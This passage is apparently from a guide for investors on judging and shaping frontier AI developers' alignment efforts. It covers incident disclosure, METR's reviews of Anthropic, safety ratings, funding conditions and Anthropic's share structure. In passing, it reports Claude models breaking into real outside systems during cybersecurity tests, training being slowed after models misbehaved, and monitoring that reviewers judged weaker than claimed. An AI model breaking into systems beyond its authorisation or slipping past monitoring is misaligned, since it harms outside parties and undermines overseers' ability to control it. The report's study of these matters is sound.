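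Incidents are harder to hide, since victims or government testers may report them first. But the number a company discloses depends on how hard it looks for them. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of model activity, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed some transcripts, and staff found a fourth case in August while gathering material to share with METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely and found nothing else as serious.

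A developer that never searches its transcripts for incidents can report none and look safer than one that searches and finds some. Investors who mark developers down for each reported incident give them a reason not to search, so disclosures should state how many transcripts the developer searched, what the search could have missed and what the developer changed afterwards.

Disclosure can also reveal serious carelessness. Anthropic admitted in its August 2026 risk report that filters meant to stop Claude helping to make biological weapons had not run on some contractors' conversations for eleven months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company for revealing problems it could have kept quiet. It seems fair to credit the openness and still mark the company down for the lapse.

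### Outside review

Outside reviewers can check claims that investors cannot, provided that the developer lets them see enough. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR in October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes describe their work as fairly lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto their review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions.

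For two further studies in November, Anthropic gave METR much more access, including extensive non-public data. But it then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other AI developers. This is a sensible reason, and investors should expect to hear it often. The removal means investors have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of the evidence behind them.

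Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR should not be trusted as a check on the company. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. Benton's move from Anthropic's safety team to METR shows how small the field is, although a reviewer who has done safety work inside a developer also knows where to look for problems.

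The strongest part of the criticism is that METR cannot make Anthropic act on its conclusions, although it can publish unwelcome ones and has done so repeatedly. So far, METR has influenced only what the company claims. In May, for example, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

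Investors can at least check which developers take part in external reviews. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside AI companies. xAI did not take part. To judge how much weight to give a review, investors should read its opening statement on access and redactions before its conclusion.

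### Delayed and withheld releases

A developer that delays a finished model gives up revenue and may lose customers for good, so a delay is one of the more expensive signs to fake. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cites the delay of Claude Mythos, a model able to find and exploit unknown software flaws, among decisions that cost the company money. That delay shows that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety, but it is less direct evidence about alignment because the danger came mainly from what people might do with the model. Cotra reports a case more closely related to alignment, in which both OpenAI and Anthropic said they had slowed some training after their models misbehaved.

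Outsiders rarely know when a company would otherwise have released a model. A developer short of chips, or with an unreliable product, can describe an unavoidable delay as caution. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to act as it did in several of them. Some delays are not the developer's choice. Within days of Fable 5's release in June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it, and the company deserves no credit for obeying. A delay is better evidence that a developer prioritises alignment if the developer announced beforehand what would have to change before release, and if a rival sold a similar model in the meantime.

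### Anthropic's dropped promise

Anthropic presents safety as its purpose. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, it backed this up by setting out the safeguards required at each level of model capability. It committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, which the company adopted on 24 February 2026, has no such unilateral commitment.

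The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the promise to pause, but it requires a safety roadmap, risk reports and external review of those reports. It also has an appendix on commitments that relate to what competitors do. The METR reviews are part of this same policy, so counting only the dropped promise would miss a gain in outside scrutiny.

GovAI identifies two main reasons for the change. One is a collective action problem. If a single careful developer stops while the others carry on, only that developer loses out, and the danger arrives anyway. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The other reason is perverse incentives. For instance, a rigid trigger can tempt a company to decide that its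 model falls just short of the threshold.

Amodei adds that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry far more effectively if it stays at the frontier. This may be true, but it would justify almost any decision to keep up with rivals, so an investor cannot use it to tell a careful developer from a careless one.

The main objection is that a promise to pause is valuable because it binds when pausing would hurt the developer, and that Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But a commenter on the essay remembered Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic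 Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some observers now consider developers' safety commitments worthless.

A published promise still has some value, because the company has to explain itself if it drops it. But a promise the company can amend alone deserves much less weight than one somebody else can enforce. Investors should also save each version of the policy. Anthropic put four versions into effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026. Its policy page lists marked-up comparisons for the last three, but none for version 3.0, which made the largest change.

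Dropping the promise does little to separate Anthropic from its closest rivals. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. But without the promise, Anthropic loses one of the clearest ways it might have stood out.

METR's October review bears more directly on alignment. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low" in February. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with "low" as their best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples left out of the public version,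 they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This verdict doesn't show investors that a developer prioritises alignment, because a careless developer with equally limited models could get the same one. The reassurance also weakens as models improve. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

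Mowshowitz writes that a company can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". An investor choosing between Anthropic and xAI only needs to know which is better, but one deciding whether to fund any leading developer needs to know whether the best is good enough. On METR's evidence, a safety-minded investor could reasonably decline to fund even the best of them.

### Safety ratings

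The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, tries to combine many of these signs in an index, the fourth edition of which it published in July 2026. Its staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent a survey to the nine companies, five of which answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, using US school grades from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each of six domains, then averaged the six results.

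| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
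| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The domain closest to alignment is existential safety, which covers a company's strategy for controlling very powerful AI, its monitoring of models used internally, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI both received a D+ there, the highest grade any company got. Going by the letter grades, about 85 per cent of Anthropic's overall lead over OpenAI comes from governance, current harms and information sharing. The grades for each domain are more useful to an investor who cares about alignment, because the overall grade also reflects things like watermarks on AI images, user privacy and military contracts.

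The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and cannot verify what companies tell it. The grades therefore partly measure openness. Under information sharing, a company gains credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. xAI skipped the survey for the first time in this edition and fell from fourth place to seventh. Some of that fall may reflect missing information, though the reviewers also found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team.

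Reviewers choose their own weights, which lets them use their expertise, but their individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot see how far they disagreed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs. The scores also use evidence only up to June, before Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins and METR published its autumn reviews.

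Other ratings are narrower. SaferAI, a research non-profit, ranks companies' published frameworks and last updated its ranking in July 2026. AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, tracked what developers do to prevent catastrophes, but its last update was in September 2025. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scored how much companies disclosed about their models in 2023 and 2024. The Future of Life Institute's index uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its frameworks domain and AI Lab Watch's list of research for its existential safety domain, so its agreement with either of them is not independent confirmation.

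It is unclear whether any fund or ESG rating firm uses these grades. A conventional ESG score would be a poor substitute because it covers a whole company. A score for Alphabet mixes Google DeepMind with advertising, and one for SpaceX mixes xAI with rockets. Investors in a fund that advertises responsible AI can ask its manager which developer rating the fund uses and whether a bad grade has ever changed the fund's holdings.

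### Standard disclosures and safety-washing

Ratings would be more reliable if every developer had to report the same facts in the same form. Tomei and colleagues propose standard disclosures as the basis for the insurance, audits and investor checks they favour. The disclosures would cover how a company acquires data and protects privacy, its energy use, how it allocates computing power, how it intends its models to behave, how well it can interpret them, its open-source practices, and its adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

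Only some of these bear on alignment. Computing power looks the most promising, because a developer could report how much of it goes to alignment, the figure investors most lack. Tomei and colleagues also recognise a trade-off between disclosure and protecting intellectual property. Anthropic's redactions show how much a developer may want to hold back even from readers of a safety review.

Some companies may engage in "safety-washing", making themselves look safer than they are. One argument is that insurance could make this less attractive, because insurers have to price risks accurately. An insurer that believes a false safety claim charges too little and pays for any accidents. Investors are less protected against safety-washing, because a fund that believes the same claim may still do very well if the developer grows quickly and no accident happens while the fund holds its shares. Insurers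 also learn from past insurance claims, but there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from.

Relying on scores can also change what developers do. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which four kinds of funder allocate money among six developers each month, based on test scores, market share, news coverage and past incidents. High scorers therefore attract more money, which gives developers more reason to train for the tests. The funders' behaviour is an assumption drawn from earlier research, so the simulation is not evidence that real funders act this way.

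Suppose a test gives 50 per cent of its weight to reasoning, 40 per cent to coding and 10 per cent to safety. A developer that improves its coding by 10 points gains 4 points on the test, while the same improvement in safety gains 1. If funders follow the score, the developer will put its effort into coding. In the simulation, developers never see the weights but gradually infer them from their results. The published score is a developer's best so far, so a later bad result does not lower it.

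Dave and colleagues then tried keeping the test questions and their weighting private. This narrowed the gap between scores and customers' satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few, so secrecy doesn't reliably make a score trustworthy. They describe the simulation as a way of generating hypotheses, and customer satisfaction is very different from alignment. Still, funders who want to reward alignment should avoid tying their money to a single score that developers can study.

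### Weighing the signs

An investor still has to combine the signs. The scorecard below scores two invented developers from 0 to 10. Developer A has an impressive framework but lets outsiders see little. Developer B has a thin framework but gives outside reviewers wide access and lets them publish freely. The last two columns weight the same scores differently.

| Sign | Developer A | Developer B | Weight favouring policies | Weight favouring verification |
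|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published framework | 9 | 5 | 40% | 10% |
| Money, staff and computing power | 6 | 5 | 10% | 10% |
| Test results and incidents disclosed | 7 | 5 | 20% | 20% |
| Outside verification | 3 | 8 | 10% | 40% |
| Costly delays | 4 | 5 | 10% | 10% |
| Commitments kept | 5 | 6 | 10% | 10% |

A scores 6.8 and B scores 5.4 when the weights favour policies, but A scores 5.0 and B scores 6.3 when they favour verification. B overtakes A once about 16 percentage points of weight have moved from the framework to outside verification, when the two signs count almost equally. Reasonable people could choose weights on either side of that point.

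Investors should fix the weights before scoring any developer, then repeat the sum with different ones. If the order changes, the investor shouldn't move money between the two developers based on the scorecard. It is more useful to ask each for what it lacks, which is access for reviewers at A and a framework with clear triggers at B. There is also a good case for starting with weights that favour verification, because a careless developer can copy a rival's framework in a week but would find it harder to pass an unrestricted and well-informed review.

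The same check works on the Future of Life Institute's grades. Anthropic scores higher than xAI in every domain, so no choice of weights can reverse their order. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is less secure. The institute puts Anthropic ahead in five domains, though its lead in existential safety is too small to change the letter grade. OpenAI is slightly ahead in risk assessment, partly because it works with a wider range of outside testers. If an investor gave most of the weight to outside testing, Anthropic's overall lead would be much smaller and might disappear.

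## Investing in private developers and negotiating conditions

Once an investor knows what a developer lacks, such as access for outside reviewers, it can ask for that as a condition of funding. A private round is the best time to ask because the money goes to the company itself, few institutions can supply enough to matter, and each can negotiate its own contract. By contrast, people who bought shares in Anthropic's public offering had to accept the terms in the prospectus.

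Developers accept demanding conditions when they need the money, as OpenAI did when funders tied part of their investment to its corporate restructuring. Safety-minded investors who want to negotiate conditions with OpenAI have little time left before its planned stock market listing.

### What an investor can ask for

| Term | What the investor gets | What it costs the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Board seat | A vote on major decisions, including who runs the company | Founders give up some control |
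| Observer seat | A place at board meetings without a vote | Little, apart from the risk of leaks |
| Information rights | Regular reports, which could cover alignment spending, test results and incidents | Staff time, and the risk that secrets reach competitors |
| Consent rights | A veto over listed actions, such as releasing a model that no outsider has evaluated | Possibly billions of dollars, if a veto delays a model |
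| Staged money | The power to withhold later payments if the developer misses a safety milestone | Uncertain funding, which makes it harder to order chips in advance |
| Limits on changing the charter | A veto over weakening the company's public purpose or its safety bodies | Less freedom to restructure or to attract later investors |

Several of these conditions give an investor less power than they seem to. A director owes a duty to the company as a whole, not to the investor who nominated them, and has one vote among perhaps seven. Consent rights in venture deals usually belong to a whole class of shares, so a small investor can use them only if other holders agree. An investor who wants a right of its own needs a *side letter*, a separate contract with the company.

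A sought-after developer can refuse any of these terms because somebody else will invest without them. It may also have good reason to refuse to give several investors a veto over releases, since one might block a release for commercial advantage, and some investors, like Google at Anthropic, are also competitors. Information rights and observer seats are the most realistic requests because they don't let an investor stop anything. They could still reveal how much computing power goes to alignment, which outsiders rarely learn.

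Staged money is a stronger tool, and developers already know how it works. Before Anthropic listed, its agreement with Google still offered it another $20 billion subject to conditions, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. A safety-minded investor could divide $100 million in a similar way:

- $40 million when the contract is signed;
- $30 million once outside evaluators have had full access to the next model and published their findings;
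- $30 million once the developer has monitored the AI agents it uses internally for six months and reported what the monitoring missed.

These milestones pay the developer for looking for problems and reporting them, not for finding few.

Threatening to withhold a payment works only if the developer still needs the money when the payment is due. But withholding money the developer needs could also leave it short of cash and tempt it to cut alignment work. The contract could reduce that risk by releasing the withheld money only to fix the failure that led the investor to withhold it.

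The contract should also set out what happens if the developer breaks it. An investor who sues usually has to show a financial loss, but a developer that skips a safety test may make its investors richer. The contract could instead require the company to buy back the shares at a set price, or allow the investor to tell the public about the breach.

### Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board

The best-known attempt to buy influence over a developer was a grant rather than an investment. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, awarded $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy offered general support instead, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky,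 would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work.

Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research. OpenAI listed him among its directors again in early 2018.

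Little is public about how Karnofsky used his board seat. Open Philanthropy planned to review each year whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did in concrete ways. Defenders of the grant say it led to good changes that they must keep confidential, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Karnofsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that much of the point had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, but he did not name one that the seat had changed. He agreed that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, but thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and cared more about the risks than the company that would probably have existed in its place.

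In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued that if Open Philanthropy's grant made no real difference to OpenAI, then OpenAI must instead have been getting endorsement as a safety project. Open Philanthropy itself noted that OpenAI had significant funding from elsewhere. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

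A respected safety funder's endorsement can be a good bargaining tool because it is harder for a developer to replace than cash. But the funder gives most of that endorsement on the day it announces the deal. The funder cannot give it in stages, and withdrawing it means publicly admitting a mistake.

Personal ties also complicated the board seat. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, then a researcher at OpenAI. After the Amodeis left to found Anthropic, Karnofsky gave up the seat in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. She was one of the directors who dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. They had the legal power to remove him, but he returned within days and Toner left the board.

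Investors who negotiate a seat can avoid at least one of these problems by agreeing at the start on what they may publish about their work. Otherwise nobody can judge later whether the seat was worth the money.

### Tallinn, Moskovitz and Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has tried to influence developers as a shareholder. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups and said he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". A worried investor who joins a funding round may take the place of one who would have pushed for quick profits. This could help even if the company receives no extra money, provided shareholders have some influence.

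Tallinn was an early backer and board member of DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. He did not want a seat on its board and argued for Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, who he thought would represent his concerns well. In an April 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, he said a seat would have been a conflict of interest and would have interfered with his work at the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn co-founded that institute, so his investment in Anthropic is relevant to its safety index, which ranks Anthropic first, although outside experts give the grades.

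In 2023 Tallinn told Semafor that "Plan A failed". Anthropic and other developers he had funded had not signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause. He complained that people in the industry worried privately but publicly avoided any step to address the problem. He had also come to think that even conscientious companies were moving too fast to keep AI under control.

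Anthropic's decision not to sign the letter is weak evidence of failure by itself, because the company told Semafor that it never signs petitions. Tallinn still thought Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than any other developer he had seen, and said it could have released its Claude chatbot much earlier. But he was no longer sure that anyone should be building such systems.

He later said more about how little influence his shares gave him. He told Hsu that each stakeholder has had less say as Anthropic has grown, and that events there are hard to follow from outside the San Francisco area. Asked whether he had helped persuade the company to delay its Mythos model, he said that he had not done so directly, and that he cannot make a company do something it does not want to do.

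Tallinn, one of Anthropic's first investors, now puts more hope in governments than in his influence as a shareholder. By December 2026 he was calling for a halt to AI training, though he would let people go on using current models. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* that he praised the Trump administration for stopping the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

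Moskovitz, another of Anthropic's earliest investors, who attended board meetings as an observer, has moved in a similar direction. On the day Anthropic listed, he told the New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. The article, reproduced in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026), adds that the couple moved their stake, now worth billions, to a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally.

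Both men had unusually good access to Anthropic, and neither says that this access slowed the company down. They may still have had an effect, because shareholders who wanted faster growth might have made Anthropic less careful than it is, though nobody can observe what would have happened under them.

### Three foundations buy shares from FTX

Impact investors, who want a social benefit as well as a return, came to Anthropic later and with much less money. Mike Kubzansky ran Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment arm of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. He asked Anthropic whether it would like a shareholder who cared about its mission, but he was too late for the funding round then under way. Anthropic later told him about the shares that the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX had to sell.

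In spring 2024 Omidyar Network spent $1.5 million on Anthropic shares, the Ford Foundation $5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million. Together they bought just under 250,000 shares at about $30 each, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. This was less than 1 per cent of the FTX estate's sale of Anthropic shares.

Anthropic received none of the money, so it had no reason to offer anything in return. The foundations got no side letters or special agreements. They hoped for regular conversations with the company, but their main request, that workers have a say when employers introduce AI, has little to do with alignment. Kubzansky said the foundations were "under no illusions" about their influence.

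All three said they would sell if Anthropic failed to live up to its values, but a sale that small would hardly affect the share price. A couple of other foundations had decided against taking part. According to Kubzansky, they asked about Anthropic, "What do they need our money for?"

ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI* reports that the stake had risen about 30-fold by April 2026 and had given the foundations a better view of the industry. That rise would make a $7.5 million purchase worth about $225 million, or $150 million if the purchase was only $5 million, as the later article says. A foundation could do a lot of good by spending that gain on alignment research, probably more than it could by talking to Anthropic as a very small shareholder.

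Kubzansky has since been setting up an investor network and a fund for companies that make AI safer, for example by auditing algorithms or detecting deepfakes. An investment of $1.5 million could make up a large part of a start-up's funding round and secure terms that Anthropic would never grant for that amount. Investors who care about alignment would need to choose carefully among these companies, because some of their products, such as deepfake detectors, don't make a model pursue what its makers intend.

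### Whether safety-minded money sped up the race

Critics object that safety-minded investors helped to create another competitor, pushing every developer to move faster. Tallinn worried about this when he invested. He told Semafor that a safety-focused company was great, but that "this is proliferation". In his interview with Hsu, he said that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind had planned to build a comfortable lead and then use it to make AI safer. That plan stopped working when OpenAI appeared, followed by Anthropic and xAI, because researchers and ideas moved between the companies and kept any one of them from getting far ahead.

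The objection has become more common among people who work on AI safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026). Critics also argue that early support from well-known safety funders helped Anthropic recruit engineers who would not have joined an ordinary start-up.

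Anthropic replies that it has tried to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety as well as on performance. This claim has some support. Tallinn told Hsu that the delay of Mythos was the first serious counterexample to his own belief that companies will not regulate themselves, and that one company's restraint might relieve the pressure on the others. But a single delay, five years after Anthropic's founding, does little to offset the competition the company has added in that time.

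Another reply is that other investors would have funded Anthropic anyway. Its founders had led important work at OpenAI, and people with that kind of record rarely struggle to raise money. On this view, Anthropic would have grown just as fast with ordinary venture capital, but with shareholders who cared less about safety. Defenders of the OpenAI grant argue similarly that without the $30 million, OpenAI would have turned to profit-seeking investors sooner.

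Anthropic's later funding supports this only in part. Google invested $300 million in early 2023, and Menlo Ventures later led a $750 million round, but both deals came after ChatGPT's success had made investors eager to fund AI. Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX led Anthropic's second round in 2022. Like Tallinn, he had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members worry a great deal about AI. The two rounds before ChatGPT are therefore weak evidence of what ordinary investors would have paid.

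Records from 2021 could settle much of this. If Anthropic turned away firm offers from ordinary venture funds at a similar price, then Tallinn's money made little difference to how fast it grew. If it had no such offers, or would have needed another year to find them, the critics are right that his money sped up its growth. Timing matters as well as the total raised, because a company that starts a year later may lose its best recruits.

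It would still be unclear whether Anthropic's existence sped up its rivals. Relevant evidence would include internal documents showing that OpenAI or Google brought forward a release or a training run because of Anthropic, and evidence of what Anthropic's founders would have done otherwise. If they would have stayed at OpenAI and trained the same models there, Anthropic added less to the race than critics think. An investor considering a new developer could collect this evidence before investing, by asking who else has made an offer and where the founders would otherwise work.

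### A $100 million cheque

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the rival funder. Suppose a safety-minded investor offers $100 million to a private developer. If the investor stayed out, a rival funder would supply some of that money at the same price and ask for no safety conditions. The developer's extra cash is then:

*Extra cash = $100 million × (1 − share the rival would supply)*

Suppose also that the developer spends 10 per cent of new money on alignment, and that its owners gain 30 cents from each dollar they raise, after allowing for the shares they give up (both figures are invented). Without the investor, the owners would lose 30 cents for each dollar the rival did not replace, so they would refuse any condition that cost them more than that in total.

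| Share the rival would supply | Extra cash for the developer | Extra alignment spending | Extra spending on everything else | Most expensive condition the owners would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | $100 million | $10 million | $90 million | $30 million |
| 50 per cent | $50 million | $5 million | $45 million | $15 million |
| 95 per cent | $5 million | $0.5 million | $4.5 million | $1.5 million |

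In the bottom row, the investor has barely sped up the developer but has very little to bargain with. A condition costing $1.5 million might cover an outside review, but not a delay to a model. In the top row, the investor could demand much more, but would be responsible for $90 million of spending that mostly makes models more powerful. So an investor who says others would have provided the money anyway cannot also claim that providing it brought much influence.

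The main exception is a funder whose endorsement helps the developer recruit. The developer may accept a demanding condition from such a funder even if it could easily replace the cash. Anthropic's founders may have valued Tallinn and Moskovitz partly for this reason in 2021. But an endorsement that attracts talented researchers can also speed up the developer's progress, an effect the table omits.

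The table also leaves out what the rival does with the money it keeps. In the bottom row, the rival still has $95 million. If it invests half of that, $47.5 million, in another AI developer, total funding for AI rises by $52.5 million instead of $5 million. Displacing a careless investor from a careful developer could also lead it to fund a careless developer instead.

The table row that applies to a developer changes as the developer grows. A $100 million investment would have covered four-fifths of Anthropic's first funding round, but it is less than a thousandth of what the company's share sales raised in November 2026. An investor who wants to negotiate conditions should look for a developer that few others will fund, and then consider whether that developer's existence makes the world better off.

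### Loans, insurance and catastrophe bonds

Some contracts could reward a company financially for safety without giving the investor any say in how it is run. One is a loan whose interest rate falls if the borrower meets agreed targets. Banks already make such loans with environmental and social targets, but a loan tied to alignment work is still only an idea.

The discount would have to be large to change a developer's behaviour much. If Anthropic drew all of the $2.5 billion credit line it arranged in 2025, a discount of 10 basis points would save it $2.5 million a year. That could pay for an outside review, but no developer would delay a profitable model for it. The lender would also need a target that the borrower could not easily meet without making real progress, and few such targets exist for alignment.

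Tomei and colleagues point to several commercial ventures that already insure against some AI risks. They compare this with cyber insurance, where insurers charge more to companies with poor security or refuse to cover them. Similarly, as premiums rose in areas prone to natural disasters, owners of commercial property fitted new roofs and made other improvements to get better rates. An investor could use the same pressure by requiring a developer to buy liability cover from an insurer that inspects the developer's safeguards.

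Insurers will find it harder to price cover for AI than for roofs. Tomei and colleagues note that outsiders cannot easily see why a model fails, that courts have not settled who is liable, and that many businesses rely on the same few models. One fault in a shared model could therefore produce thousands of claims at once. Insurance also works poorly for the disasters that matter most to alignment. A developer worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can lose at most $1 trillion, so it has little reason to pay for cover above that amount.

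Catastrophe bonds could spread very large losses among more investors. An insurer sells, say, $100 million of bonds and holds the money in safe assets. If a defined disaster happens, the insurer keeps the money to pay claims; otherwise, the buyers get it back with interest. If the chance of the disaster is 2 per cent a year, the buyers expect to lose $2 million a year and will want at least that much extra interest. If better monitoring halved that chance, the extra interest could fall to $1 million, and the insurer could pass some of the saving on to the developer.

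Such bonds exist for hurricanes and earthquakes but have only been proposed for AI. Tomei and colleagues think a market might develop after AI incidents large enough to affect society, which would be too late to prevent the first of them. Buyers would also have to agree on what counts as a disaster. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike software update crashed computers around the world, and the outage showed that the event defined in a contract may not match the losses people suffer.

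## Checking who controls a developer before buying its shares

Someone who buys listed shares must accept the company's existing rules. The company explains these in its prospectus, the document it must give investors when it sells new shares, and in the attached exhibits. An investor hoping to influence how a developer handles alignment should read these documents before buying, because voting has little effect if somebody else can always outvote them.

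Most of a prospectus has no bearing on control, so it helps to read with four questions in mind:

- Who elects and removes the directors? The description of the company's shares gives the votes that each class carries and the board seats it fills.
- Who can change the rules? The charter, usually an exhibit, sets the majority needed for each kind of change and names any group with a veto.
- Who can stop the release of a model? Charters rarely cover this, so the investor also needs the developer's safety framework.
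- Who can go to court if the company breaks its own rules? The answer may be in a separate contract, such as a trust agreement.

Anthropic's filing of 26 October 2026 is a good one to practise on, since Anthropic itself calls its structure "novel".

### Anthropic's five classes of share

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and earlier investors | One per share, together 49.9 per cent of the general vote | Yes |
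| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Elects four of the seven directors, one of them only with a board committee's consent | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (a single share) | 50.1 per cent of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |

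Suppose every Class A holder votes for a proposal that Anthropic should let outsiders test each new model. If the founders cast the Class F share against it, the proposal loses by 50.1% to 49.9%. The founders keep their majority even if Anthropic sells more Class A shares or the founders give their own shares away.

If most of the founders cannot agree on how to cast the Class F share, its votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A proposal with 60 per cent of the Class A vote would then pass. A safety-minded shareholder therefore has the best chance of winning a vote when the founders are split.

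The Class F share disappears after 90 days in which fewer than three of the seven founders remain in their joint company, which could be decades away. Class A holders would then fill the three board seats that the founders fill now. But the board would divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so shareholders would need several annual meetings to replace those directors.

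Class N shares generally turn into Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unconnected buyer. Zinner puts Amazon's stake at 14.6 per cent of Anthropic's stock and Google's at 13.4 per cent. If either sold its stake on the market, the buyers would gain votes that the seller never had.

Outside investors had more say before the listing. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking its shareholders to approve the founders' special share. That was probably the shareholders' last chance to demand something for alignment in return.

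### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the trust so that people with no financial interest in the company would choose most of its directors. The trust has five seats, one of which was empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The trustees appoint their own successors and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. The current four are Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look suited to good corporate governance rather than to AI safety. An investor who cares about alignment has reason to watch who gets the fifth seat.

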